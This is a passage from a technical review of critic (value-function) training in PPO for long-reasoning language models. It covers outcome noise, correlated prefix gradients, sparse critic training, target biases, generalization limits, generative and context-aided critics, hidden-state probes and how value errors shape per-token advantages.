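Giving the critic more input, as Manvi and colleagues did, does not change its training labels. Each label is the final reward of one response, and the critic has to learn from these labels how every step changed the chance of success.

### One noisy outcome per prefix

A long prefix rarely appears twice in training, so the critic has to pool the outcomes of many similar prefixes. Suppose a certain kind of mistake lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.5. Measuring that drop with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 200 responses that contain the mistake and 200 comparable ones that don't. Li and colleagues trained on batches of 512 responses, each up to 8,192 tokens long, so a batch could contain about four million prefixes but only 512 outcomes.

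Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, use the law of total variance to separate the noise in these outcomes from the part that a critic could predict. Let $p_t$ be the true value after $t$ tokens. Over all responses to one prompt, with right-or-wrong rewards,

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[p_t(1-p_t)\big] + \operatorname{Var}(p_t)$$

The first term is noise, and the second measures how much the responses already differ in their chances of success. For a prompt that the policy solves half the time, the total variance is 0.25. If half the responses have a value of 0.4 after a few hundred tokens and the other half have 0.6, the second term is only 0.01, so 96% of the variance in the labels is noise. The noise shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain, so the labels grow more informative from the early steps to the end of a response.

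The same noise enters the critic's updates. For a value head that computes $v = w^\top h$, and a loss of half the squared error, the mean squared size of the gradient from one prefix is

$$\lVert h \rVert^2 \big[(v-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big]$$

If the true value is 0.5 and the critic predicts 0.6, the prediction error contributes 0.01 to the expected squared difference between the prediction and the final reward, and noise in the reward contributes 0.25. The noise averages out over many responses, but it makes up a growing share of each update as the predictions improve.

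Outcome variance also differs between prompts. A prompt that the policy solves half the time has about five times the variance of one that it solves 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues computed critic gradients for 512 responses at each of three checkpoints from training a 9-billion-parameter model on coding problems with graded scores. Prompts with more variable scores produced larger gradients, and the relation was stronger at later checkpoints, as the formula predicts for an improving critic. Dividing each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards largely removed the relation. The pattern was less consistent on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

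The full method combines this weighting with smaller critic batches. On the coding problems, none of its three runs collapsed, while two of the three runs without these changes did. Uneven noise thus seems to affect stability, but a more stable critic is not necessarily better at finding decisive steps.

### The same outcome for every prefix

Every prefix of a response also has the same label, and Li and colleagues argue that this favours flat predictions. Let $v_t$ be the prediction at prefix $t$, $\bar v$ the average prediction over the response's $T$ prefixes, and $R$ the reward. Each error can be written as

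$$v_t - R = (\bar v - R) + (v_t - \bar v)$$

The deviations from $\bar v$ sum to zero, so the cross term cancels here as it did in the split of the critic's error. Squaring and averaging over the response therefore gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_t(v_t)$$

The first term compares the average prediction with the outcome. The second, which Li and colleagues call an implicit variance penalty, is the variance of the predictions within the response. This second term does not contain the reward, so its gradient pulls the predictions toward their average whether the response was right or wrong.

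Suppose a correct response, which earns a reward of 1, has true values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9 at three points. A critic that predicts these values exactly has a loss of 0.27, of which 0.19 is the squared difference between its average prediction and the reward, and 0.08 is the variance of its predictions. A critic that predicts the average, 0.57, at all three points has a lower loss on this response, 0.19, because its predictions don't vary.

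### Why the penalty does not favour flat predictions on average

That comparison reverses when we include the other possible outcomes. From the prefix with a value of 0.2, four out of five continuations fail, and in those responses the low prediction reduces the loss. At every prefix, predicting the true value gives the smallest expected squared error, whatever the critic predicts at other prefixes. Li and colleagues note that prefixes with the same label can have different true values.

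An example shows how the variance term is consistent with this. A policy solves a problem half the time, and one decisive step changes the value to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The table gives the expected loss over two prefixes, one before the step and one after.

| Critic | Error of the average prediction | Variance within the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0.5 both times | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
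| Predicts the true values | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The varying predictions add 0.04 through the variance term, but they lower the first term by 0.12 because the average prediction now depends on how the step went. Unlike an ordinary regularization penalty, the variance term does not shift the best solution, because it is only one part of a loss whose minimum is at the true values. It can therefore flatten predictions only if the critic has too little data, capacity or training to reach that minimum.

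With limited data, a critic can lower its training loss by memorizing outcomes. Its loss on a response is lowest when it predicts the final reward $R$, either 0 or 1, at every token. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported the same problem with AlphaGo's value network in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. When they trained the network on complete games, where successive positions differ by one stone and share one result, its mean squared error was 0.19 on training positions but 0.37 on new ones. They then trained on 30 million positions, each from a separate game, and the error was 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

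Their measurements show overfitting, but they did not test whether predictions changed too little within a game. The second dataset also had far more independent outcomes, and its games were played by a program instead of people. Training a language-model critic on fewer prefixes per response removes the repetition but adds no new outcomes.

Li and colleagues tested a critic in FrozenLake, a simulated grid where an agent on slippery ground tries to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. As they enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate. Limited capacity or data may explain this result, because a larger grid has more values to learn from the same amount of training. If the critic trains on final outcomes, the variance term is present at every grid size, so its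 presence alone cannot explain why the flattening got worse.

The running-total critic in *TPPO* scores two points higher in sign accuracy than an ordinary critic with the same loss. Both critics have the same best solution, so the difference must come from how training changes the predictions or how they generalize. It is too small to suggest that adding up predictions differently solves most of the problem.

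### Neighbouring prefixes produce nearly the same update

Li and colleagues give a second explanation that concerns the overlap between prefixes. For a linear value head and squared error, the gradient from prefix $t$ is

$$g_t = 2(v_t - R)\,h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the critic's hidden state. Two neighbouring prefixes differ by one token and share the reward $R$. If their hidden states and predictions are also similar, their gradients are almost parallel. Thousands of prefixes then repeat one update, including its noise, instead of averaging the noise away.

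The researchers measured the alignment of hidden states and of gradients within responses in a 4-billion-parameter critic at early, middle and late stages of PPO training. Both stayed close to 100%, on a plot whose scale starts at about 98.8%. Gradients were less similar when the prefixes were farther apart.

They also measured how uniformly an update changed a response's predictions. If $\Delta v_t$ is the change at prefix $t$ and $\overline{\Delta v}$ is the average change, their measure is

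$$E = \frac{T\,(\overline{\Delta v})^2}{\sum_t (\Delta v_t)^2}$$

$E$ equals 1 when every prediction changes by the same amount. At $E = 0.99$, the standard deviation of the changes is about 10% of their average. An update that raises the average prediction by 0.05 would raise most individual predictions by between 0.045 and 0.055. The measured values were in this range, so a typical update moved the whole curve up or down and barely changed its shape.

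That is often appropriate, since most tokens hardly change the true value. But at a decisive mistake, the prediction should stay the same before the mistake and fall after it. The critic can learn this only from the small part of the gradient that differs between the two sides. Training on identical labels may also partly explain why the hidden states are similar, although their alignment was already high at the early stage.

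### Training the critic at a few points

Li and colleagues tested both explanations with SP³O, short for sparse proximal policy optimization. It leaves the policy's objective and the rewards unchanged but computes the critic's loss at only three prefixes per response, ending 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth prefix, ending at 95%. SP³O still uses the critic's predicted value at every token to compute the policy's advantages.

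The mean squared within-response error of SP³O's critic was 36% lower than that of ordinary PPO's at the 30% point, 11% lower at 60% and 21% lower at 90%. The typical error size therefore fell by about 20%, 6% and 11%, but the critic still missed much of the variation. SP³O trained its critic at these same points, so the results are weaker evidence of its accuracy between them. Each critic also scored responses from its own policy, so part of the difference could come from how strongly the true values varied in each run.

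The hidden states became somewhat more diverse. Li and colleagues found that their median effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the states vary within a response, rose from 4.33 to 5.63. The gradient computed from final rewards was also closer to the gradient computed from Monte Carlo values. This second result is weaker evidence about the critic because the difference between the two gradients depends on $\hat V_{\text{MC}} - R$ and the hidden states, but not on the critic's predictions. That difference would shrink even if the only change were that the policy's outcomes became more certain.

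The placement of the points mattered a great deal. The table gives the resulting policies' average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Where the critic trained | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every token (ordinary PPO) | 37.60% |
| Three random points | 36.59% |
| 20%, 50% and 80% | 44.65% |
| 30%, 60% and 90%, with the late point | 45.57% |

Training on three random points in each response did no better than training on every token, although it should have if the variance penalty were harmful because it covers too many predictions. This may be because the loss at three random points, averaged over the random draws, equals the loss at every token of that response. Random selection therefore keeps the same objective and only makes its estimate noisier.

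Fixed spacing also leaves most of the penalty in place. The identity holds for any set of points, with the average and variance taken over that set. For predictions that rise steadily from 0 to 1, the variance is 0.083 over all tokens and 0.060 over the points at 30%, 60% and 90%, so about 70% of the penalty remains.

Li and colleagues interpret the placement results as support for the correlation explanation, because fixed points are always far apart. This explanation fits the comparison better, but distance between points cannot be the whole explanation unless the occasional random draws with very close points cause most of the harm. The closest two of three random points are, on average, 12.5% of the response apart, or 500 tokens in a response of 4,000. Eight evenly spaced points can be at most about 14% apart, yet a critic trained at eight points led to nearly as high a training reward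 as one trained at three. The benefit largely disappeared at 16 and 64 points.

Random draws may do poorly partly because about half of them put no point in the last 20% of a response. When Li and colleagues removed SP³O's extra point at the 95% mark, policy accuracy fell from 45.57% to 44.10%, and the share of repetitive output rose from 1.12% to 18.33%. But ordinary PPO trains on the ending of every response and still did poorly, so missing endings cannot explain both weak results.

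Sparse training also changes how much each response counts. Ordinary PPO averages over all tokens in the batch, so an 8,000-token response gets eight times the weight of a 1,000-token one. SP³O gives the longer response at most a third more weight. If the random-point run used the same averaging as SP³O, as seems likely, this change in weighting is not enough to help on its own.

A subtler difference is that SP³O selects prefixes using the response's final length. A 3,000-token prefix is at the 60% point only if the response ends at 5,000 tokens. Because length is related to correctness, the average label of the selected prefixes may differ from their true value. SP³O is good evidence that the choice of training points affects the critic and the policy, but it doesn't isolate one cause.

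### Training targets that are wrong on average

Noise and repetition leave each label correct on average, but other common practices introduce a bias. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied one of them, which is to start the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses, so it tends to give incomplete ones low scores. A critic that starts with the reward model's weights initially predicts values that rise as the response gets longer, even if the chance of success does not change.

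These false rises gave early tokens the most positive advantages. In Yuan and colleagues' PPO run, the policy's responses became much shorter and its accuracy on AIME problems fell. They then trained the critic on responses from a frozen policy before starting PPO, and response length no longer collapsed. After 100 steps of PPO, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that 150 steps caused overfitting.

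The critic's pretraining loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens are helpful. They did not compare its predictions with Monte Carlo values, so it could equally have been learning which problems are hard. Bias from a reward model is also unlikely to have caused the flat predictions that Li and colleagues found, because their critic trained for 20 batches before the policy began to change.

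Setting λ below 1 in the critic's targets introduces a second bias, because the target for an early token then comes mostly from the critic's own later predictions. At λ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens away has a weight of about 0.004%. The outcome therefore has little effect on early predictions until later predictions reflect it, and any errors in those later predictions pass into the targets for earlier tokens.

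Yuan and colleagues recommend λ = 1 for the critic and a smaller value for the policy. Their ablation on a 32-billion-parameter model gave these AIME scores:

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, λ = 0.95 | 5.6% |
| Critic pretraining, without separate λ values | 29.4% |
| Critic pretraining and separate λ values | 41.9% |

The last difference, a gain from 29.4% to 41.9%, may come from using a smaller λ for the policy, in which case it isn't evidence that reward decay harmed the critic. The middle run matches another run in the paper on AIME accuracy and two of the other three scores, and that other run used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. If these are the same run, the critic's targets did not decay in either of the last two rows, so decay can't explain the gain.

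In a cleaner test, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026, *Best Practice Critic Optimization*) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, keeping the policy's λ at 0.99. When they raised the critic's λ from 0.99 to 1, the training reward became more stable and improved faster. With the critic's λ at 0.99, the critic's explained variance, measured against its own targets, had quickly approached 1, but policy training remained unstable.

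The effect on accuracy may be modest in other settings. In Chen and colleagues' test on new data, raising the critic's λ from 0.95 to 1 lowered its mean absolute error by only 0.008. Decay also cannot explain the flat predictions in Li and colleagues' runs, which used a λ of 1.

Responses that reach the length limit can introduce another bias. Many training programs exclude them from policy updates because a low reward may only mean that the response was cut off. Zhou and colleagues show that when these responses are also excluded from the critic's training, the critic learns the chance of success among responses that finish, instead of among all responses.

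Suppose that 40% of the continuations from a prefix reach the limit and fail, and 75% of the others succeed. The true value is 0.45, but the filtered critic learns to predict 0.75. If the policy then writes without making progress until 80% of continuations would reach the limit, the true value falls to 0.15, but the filtered critic still predicts 0.75.

Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of handling unfinished responses in the coding task, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they excluded these responses from the updates to both the policy and the critic, the reward among finished responses rose, but the share that never finished approached 100%. If a critic trained only on finished responses is accurate, the policy's updates improve the reward among those responses without directly encouraging the policy to finish. Keeping all responses in both updates led to repeated collapses. Excluding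 unfinished responses only from the policy's updates gave the highest overall reward, although that run also had a sharp drop near step 160.

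## Why a critic generalizes poorly across prefixes

Predicting a prefix's value would be hard even if a critic were trained on unbiased labels at well-chosen points. Nearly every long prefix it scores is absent from its training data, and two prefixes that differ by one character can have very different values.

### Almost every long prefix is new

Qwen3 models, which many of these studies use, pick each token from a vocabulary of about 150,000. There are $150{,}000^t$ possible prefixes of $t$ tokens, which is about $6\times10^{51}$ for ten tokens and $10^{5176}$ for a thousand. This count overstates the problem, because almost all of these prefixes are gibberish that no trained policy would write.

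More realistically, the policy might have a real choice only once every 20 tokens, between two equally likely options. There would still be $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, possible versions of the first 1,000 tokens. The critic in *Unlocking the Critic* trained on 563,200 responses. If all of them had answered the same prompt, the chance that any two shared their first 1,000 tokens would have been about 1 in 7,000.

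Short prefixes do recur. Under the same assumption, the first 100 tokens have only 32 versions, so at least two of eight responses to a prompt would begin with the same 100 tokens about 60% of the time. A critic could learn the values of these early prefixes by averaging outcomes, but those values are usually close to the prompt's success rate. Attempts at the same problem later diverge, so the critic has to estimate the values of later prefixes from their resemblance to others.

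### Similar text, different values

A prefix's similarity to other prefixes is a poor guide to its outcome when one digit decides whether the answer is correct. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang et al., 2026) gives two attempts at a problem that asks for $|x-y|$, given $x+y=25$ and $xy=126$. After two identical steps, one attempt writes $(x-y)^2=(x+y)^2-4xy$ and gets the correct answer, 11. The other writes $2xy$ instead of $4xy$ and gets about 19.3. The critic can't simply learn to give $(x+y)^2-2xy$ a low score, because that expression is correct when a problem asks for $x^2+y^2$.

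Li and colleagues found that hidden states within a response are nearly parallel, which makes such distinctions harder. Suppose the hidden states of two prefixes have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.99. They are 0.14 apart, so a linear value head needs a weight vector of length at least 6.4 for its predictions to differ by 0.9. With weights that large, a harmless change of wording that moves the hidden state equally far could also change the prediction by 0.9. Training has to find weights that respond to the digit and ignore the wording, or change the network so that the digit moves the hidden state further.

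The correct predictions also change during training, because values depend on the policy. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on tasks from six domains, and its average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65 in the first 100 updates. If a critic had been accurate at the start and then stopped learning, its predictions would by then have been about 0.2 too low on average. Responses also shrank from about 6,500 tokens to 4,500, so a 4,000-token prefix went from about 60% of a typical response to about 90%.

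### A maze with known values

Some of these difficulties are absent in FrozenLake, the maze in which Li and colleagues found that predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew. The state is the agent's cell, so an $n$-by-$n$ maze has only $n^2$ states, and the agent visits the same ones repeatedly. The researchers could also compare the critic's predictions with the true value of every cell.

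Flat predictions can therefore occur without text, and even when states recur. Scarce data are one likely cause. With the same number of moves, a 16-by-16 maze gets a sixteenth as many visits per cell as a 4-by-4 maze. In a table that stored the average outcome for each cell, this would quadruple the standard error but wouldn't make the values smoother. A neural network shares what it learns between nearby cells, so it tends to predict similar values for them when data are scarce.

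We can't judge from the maze how serious this problem is for text. On slippery ground, the agent can slide back and forth between neighbouring cells, so their true values are often similar and it is reasonable for the critic to give them similar estimates. In text, a policy can't delete a wrong digit once it has written it, so the prefixes just before and after the mistake can have very different values. Enlarging the maze probably changes the labels too, because a longer route gives the agent more chances to fall into a hole, so fewer episodes succeed. Increasing training along with the number of cells would show how much of the smoothing comes from scarce data.

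### How much a single pass can compute

A critic may also do too little computation to predict the value. An ordinary critic passes the prefix through a fixed number of layers and outputs a number, however many steps the problem would take to work out. Shan and colleagues turn this into an argument from complexity theory with four premises:

1. Some value functions are P-complete. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the input length. P-complete problems are the hardest in P, and probably the hardest to speed up by working in parallel. In 2024, Guhao Feng and Han Zhong constructed decision processes whose optimal value functions are P-complete.
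2. In one pass, a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC⁰. These are the functions that circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute, where each gate checks whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length.
3. TC⁰ is smaller than P.
4. A transformer that writes out intermediate results before it answers can compute everything in P if it writes enough tokens, because each new token adds another pass.

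It follows that an ordinary critic cannot represent some value functions, however much data it gets, while a critic that reasons in writing can.

Suppose a prompt describes a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, gives its inputs and asks whether the output is true, and the policy always answers "true". The prompt's value is 1 if the output is true and 0 otherwise, so predicting it means evaluating the circuit, a standard P-complete problem. The argument needs this example because Feng and Zhong's theorem concerns the best possible policy, while a PPO critic predicts the success of the current one.

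The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is a worst-case result for inputs that grow without limit, so it has little bearing on typical mathematics problems. A one-pass critic could still be nearly right on almost all prefixes of up to 8,000 tokens, and a large enough network can compute any function on inputs of a fixed length.

No one has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P either, although most researchers believe it is. A proof would have to identify a problem in P that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot solve with polynomially many gates. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls proving such lower bounds for TC⁰ a central open problem and notes that strong bounds are missing even for circuits with three layers of threshold gates.

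A more practical objection is that the prefix already contains some of the computation. Once the policy has written down the output of every gate in the circuit, a critic only has to check each gate against its inputs, and it can check them all in parallel. The argument is therefore strongest at the start of a response and weakens as the policy writes out more of its computation. But in both the VinePPO tests and those of Liang and colleagues, critics tend to become less accurate later in the response, which a shortage of sequential computation doesn't explain by itself.

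Written reasoning may not be enough to compute an exact value either, because that value is an average over an enormous number of possible continuations. Computing it may take more than polynomial time, although sampling continuations can approximate it.

### Larger critics and critics that reason first

Shan and colleagues inferred that making an ordinary critic larger should improve it little. They tested this with critics of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all predicting values for the same frozen policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained ten critics of each size, each with a different random seed. The test used 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems, with 16 continuations per prefix. The mean squared error was similar at every size and varied sharply between seeds.

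The similar errors fit the theory. A limit on what a critic can represent applies to every seed, so it could explain why no critic gets below a certain error. But it doesn't explain why critics of the same size vary so much between seeds. That variation suggests a problem with training.

Scarce data could also have kept all the critics at a similar error. They trained on roughly 100,000 to 200,000 responses, whereas the 4-billion-parameter critic in *Unlocking the Critic* was still getting better at ranking attempts at the same problem after 563,200. The experiment also varied depth, the subject of the theory, only from 28 layers in the smallest model to 40 in the largest.

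The generative critic that Shan and colleagues propose did improve steadily with size. Its error was also lower than the ordinary critic's at every size and varied less between seeds. It writes about 300 tokens of reasoning before giving a score out of 10, which the program converts to a value between 0 and 1. It first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1-(R-\hat v)^2$, where $\hat v$ is its prediction. This reward gives it the same objective as an ordinary critic.

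In a problem about parallel tangents, the generative critic gave a correct partial solution a value of 0.6. After the policy wrongly dismissed a valid solution, the critic lowered the value to 0.1 and identified the mistake. This is a selected example, but ordinary critics usually miss this kind of drop in value.

These results are better evidence that written reasoning helps than that TC⁰ explains why. The generative critic keeps the pretrained model's output layer, so it can use what the model has learned about discussing mathematics. Its prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average reward, along with an instruction to infer the policy's ability from the partial solution. Removing these hints raised the 8-billion-parameter version's error from 0.051 to 0.058, a little under half the gap to the ordinary critic's 0.067. Skipping the imitation stage raised the error only to 0.056.

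Reasoning before every score takes a lot of computation. Shan and colleagues estimate that their method, with one score per segment of about 120 tokens, uses 2.1 times as much computation per training step as ordinary PPO. Scoring fewer points would reduce the computation but make the credit assignment coarser.

### Unfamiliar problems

Shan and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on DeepScaleR and also tested them on datasets they had not seen in training, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

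| Dataset | Shift from training, as the researchers class it | Ordinary critic, mean squared error | Generative critic, mean squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | none | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH-500 | mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA | high | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

Noise from the 16 continuations can add at most 0.016 to each error in the first row. Without that noise, the ordinary critic would still have a typical error of at least 0.23 on familiar problems, and the generative critic at least 0.19.

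The generative critic's relative advantage over the ordinary critic was larger on all three unfamiliar datasets, which Shan and colleagues take as evidence that it relies on patterns that transfer. However, error did not consistently rise on unfamiliar data. The ordinary critic's error doubled on MATH-500 but was lower on AIME and GPQA than on the training distribution.

Low errors on AIME are easy to get because the policy nearly always fails. Li and colleagues measured a 7.4% success rate for the same base model, at which always predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.074. The ordinary critic's error of 0.052 may be no better than the error from always predicting 0. MATH-500 is a more demanding test of a critic because the base model solved 54% of its problems in the same evaluation. The generative critic's error also rose on MATH-500, by about half.

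### Unfamiliar policies

Skill at mathematics isn't enough to predict whether a particular policy will succeed. Shan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the generative critic's prompt without training it for the task.

| Critic | Mean squared error with hints about the policy | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted only | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitating GPT-5's reasoning | 0.137 | 0.164 |
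| The same model after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

In the paper's sample prompt, the policy's average success rate is 0.29. At that rate, the best constant prediction has an error of at most 0.21, and less if many prefixes have intermediate values. GPT-5's predictions without the hints may therefore have been little better than a constant prediction.

Shan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5's lack of information about the policy. GPT-5 can probably identify whether a step is correct, but it can't reliably predict how often an 8-billion-parameter base model will go on to solve the problem. The hints reduced its error by about a fifth, which supports this explanation. Some of the error may simply be bias, since a model can rank prefixes well and still give scores that are consistently too high. Fitting a curve from GPT-5's scores to the measured values would have corrected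 that bias and shown how much error remained.

### Critics that see other attempts

Like Manvi and colleagues, Liang and colleagues give the critic some of this missing knowledge by showing it other attempts at the same problem. The policy makes eight attempts at each problem. To score one attempt, the critic usually receives one correct and one incorrect attempt from the other seven, labelled as such. It receives two correct attempts if all seven succeeded, or two incorrect attempts and the reference answer if all seven failed.

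For a fixed policy, this material contains no new fact about the value. The expected squared error of a critic that sees the prefix $s$ and extra material $I$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\hat v)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid s,I)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat v-\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,I])^2\big]$$

The policy continues from the prefix without access to the other attempts or the reference answer, so they don't affect its chance of success. Therefore $\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,I]$ equals $V(s)$, and the first term, the noise in the outcome, stays the same. Any improvement must come from reducing the second term, the critic's error.

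Liang and colleagues describe the gain as new information that reduces the uncertainty left by the prefix. That is accurate for a critic that lacks information about the current policy, because the other attempts show what the policy now tends to write. Otherwise the material mainly saves computation, because the critic can compare the partial response with a known correct solution instead of having to solve the problem.

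The gains were large. The first two rows below show explained variance against final rewards. The other rows come from tests of the 8-billion-parameter policies' critics at the end of training, with reference values computed from 256 continuations per prefix.

| Measure | Ordinary critic | Critic that sees other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, 4B policy and critic | 0.446 | 0.692 |
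| Explained variance, 8B policy and critic | 0.564 | 0.659 |
| Mean squared error, last tested position | about 0.15 | about 0.05 |
| Prefixes of successful responses ranked above those of failed ones, last position | 78% | 94% |
| Best prefix among attempts at one problem, last position (0% is guessing) | about 15% | about 50% |
| Correlation between predicted and measured changes, in the two main kinds of step | near 0 | about 0.2 |

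Much smaller critics kept most of the advantage. A 0.6-billion-parameter critic given other attempts as input reached an explained variance of 0.655 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, compared with 0.446 for an ordinary critic seven times its size. This is what one would expect if ordinary critics do badly because they are too small to work out the solution.

Near the end of a response, the ordinary critic has a mean squared error of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.39. Most of the response is already visible by then, so little remains to forecast, and much of the error probably comes from not recognizing whether the work is correct.

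The critic can also infer a problem's difficulty from the extra material. It receives a reference answer only when all seven other attempts failed, so the presence of one could be enough for it to predict a low value. This probably accounts for some of the gain in explained variance, but it can't explain the better ranking of attempts at the same problem. The ranking test also excluded sets of prefixes whose measured values were too close together to rank reliably. The tests used training prompts, though, and each critic scored its own policy's responses.

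Even with solutions to compare, the critic tracked changes between steps only weakly. Its correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variance in the measured changes. Some of the remaining variance is sampling noise, and some depends on whether the policy will fix its mistakes, which a correct solution does not show.

Liang and colleagues also tried a critic that received only the reference answer, but they report the resulting policy's accuracy, not the critic's. For the 4-billion-parameter model, policy accuracy was 43.5% with ordinary PPO, 45.6% with the answer alone and 50.3% with the full method. The answer alone apparently helped much less than seeing how other attempts succeeded and failed.

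### What the policy's hidden states contain

The policy may already compute some of what the critic lacks. Choi and colleagues tested this with POISE, a training method that replaces the critic with a linear regression on the policy's hidden states. For Qwen3-4B, the regression predicts the success rate for the prompt from the hidden states at layer 19, averaged over the last ten tokens of the prompt and the last ten of the reasoning, and from three measures of how uncertain the policy was about its next tokens.

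Choi and colleagues compared the probe with a separate critic the same size as the policy, trained on the same 4,096 examples. Across 20 combinations of policy and dataset, the probe had a lower mean absolute error in 16 and a higher correlation with measured success rates in 18. For Qwen3-4B on the DAPO-Math problems, the probe's error was 0.141 and its correlation 0.87, compared with 0.262 and 0.68 for the critic.

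However, the critic read only the prompt, while the probe also had information from a complete response. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, a probe that used only the prompt's hidden states had an error of 0.234 and a correlation of 0.57, so it was not clearly better than the critic. A set of 4,096 examples is also very small for training billions of parameters. When Choi and colleagues trained a critic on the growing record of a full run, it became slightly more accurate than the probe.

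POISE also predicts one value per prompt. To keep the gradient unbiased, it uses one response to set the baseline for another, so it cannot give different credit to different steps. Its results show that hidden states contain a lot of information about difficulty, which ordinary critics also learn well, but not that they contain the value of each prefix.

Some evidence from simpler settings suggests that hidden states encode value. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) used a linear readout of language-model agents' hidden states to recover the value of possible actions in two environments, across several model sizes. The agents sometimes chose the worse action even when the readout ranked the better one higher. Hista's accuracy also suggests that similar hidden states often have similar values.

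Results for long mathematical reasoning are less encouraging. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. A probe that predicted whether the final answer was correct had an AUC of 0.81 at both sizes. A classifier that used only simple features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

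They then looked for the step at which a failed response became unrecoverable, meaning its estimated value never again rose above 0.1. Each step was at least 400 tokens long. For the smaller model, a probe trained to find this step did not beat a simple rule in any of ten runs. The rule guessed a late step from the response's length alone. For the larger model, a probe trained on the success rates of sampled continuations did worse than the rule with all five random seeds. The average of five probes beat the rule in one of two settings for the smaller model.

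The rule is hard to beat because these steps usually come late. The test also used few continuations per prefix, at most eight for the smaller model's reference steps, so some of those steps are probably misplaced. Whether a value recovers depends on what the policy generates next, so even a probe given the exact value of every prefix so far could not always identify the step when it occurred.

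## What value errors do to per-token advantages

In PPO, a critic's errors affect the policy only through the advantages computed from the critic's predictions. Depending on λ, the same wrong prediction can add a little noise or reverse the training signal.

### A failed response with four steps

In this example, a four-step response fails, and the true values before each step are 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1. The first two steps help, the third is a serious mistake, and the fourth finishes the wrong answer. The table compares a perfect critic with a flat one that always predicts 0.5, treating each step as one action.

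| Step | True value before it | λ = 0, perfect critic | λ = 0, flat critic | λ = 1, perfect critic | λ = 1, flat critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

At λ = 0, the perfect critic gives the true advantages. The flat critic assigns all the negative advantage to the last step, which lowered the expected reward only slightly, and none to the mistake.

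At λ = 1, even the perfect critic gives every step a negative advantage, because the response failed. The second step gets −0.6, although it raised the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9. But 90% of the continuations after that step succeed, and in those responses the step gets +0.4. Its average advantage is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = +0.3, which is its true advantage.

The flat critic gives −0.5 to every step at λ = 1. A group-average baseline does the same for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. All the steps share one outcome, so only changes in the critic's predictions can give them different credit. *TPPO* writes this as

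$$\hat A_t - \hat A_{t+1} = V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

With the perfect critic, the third step's advantage is 0.8 lower than the fourth's, which is the size of the fall in value.

### Why the errors cancel on average at λ = 1

At λ = 1, the critic's prediction is a baseline $b(s)$ that depends on the prefix but not on the token chosen next. Its contribution to the expected gradient at that prefix is

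$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first equality holds because $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and a baseline that is the same for every possible token doesn't change the expected gradient. Schulman and colleagues prove more generally that the baseline can depend on anything that came before the token.

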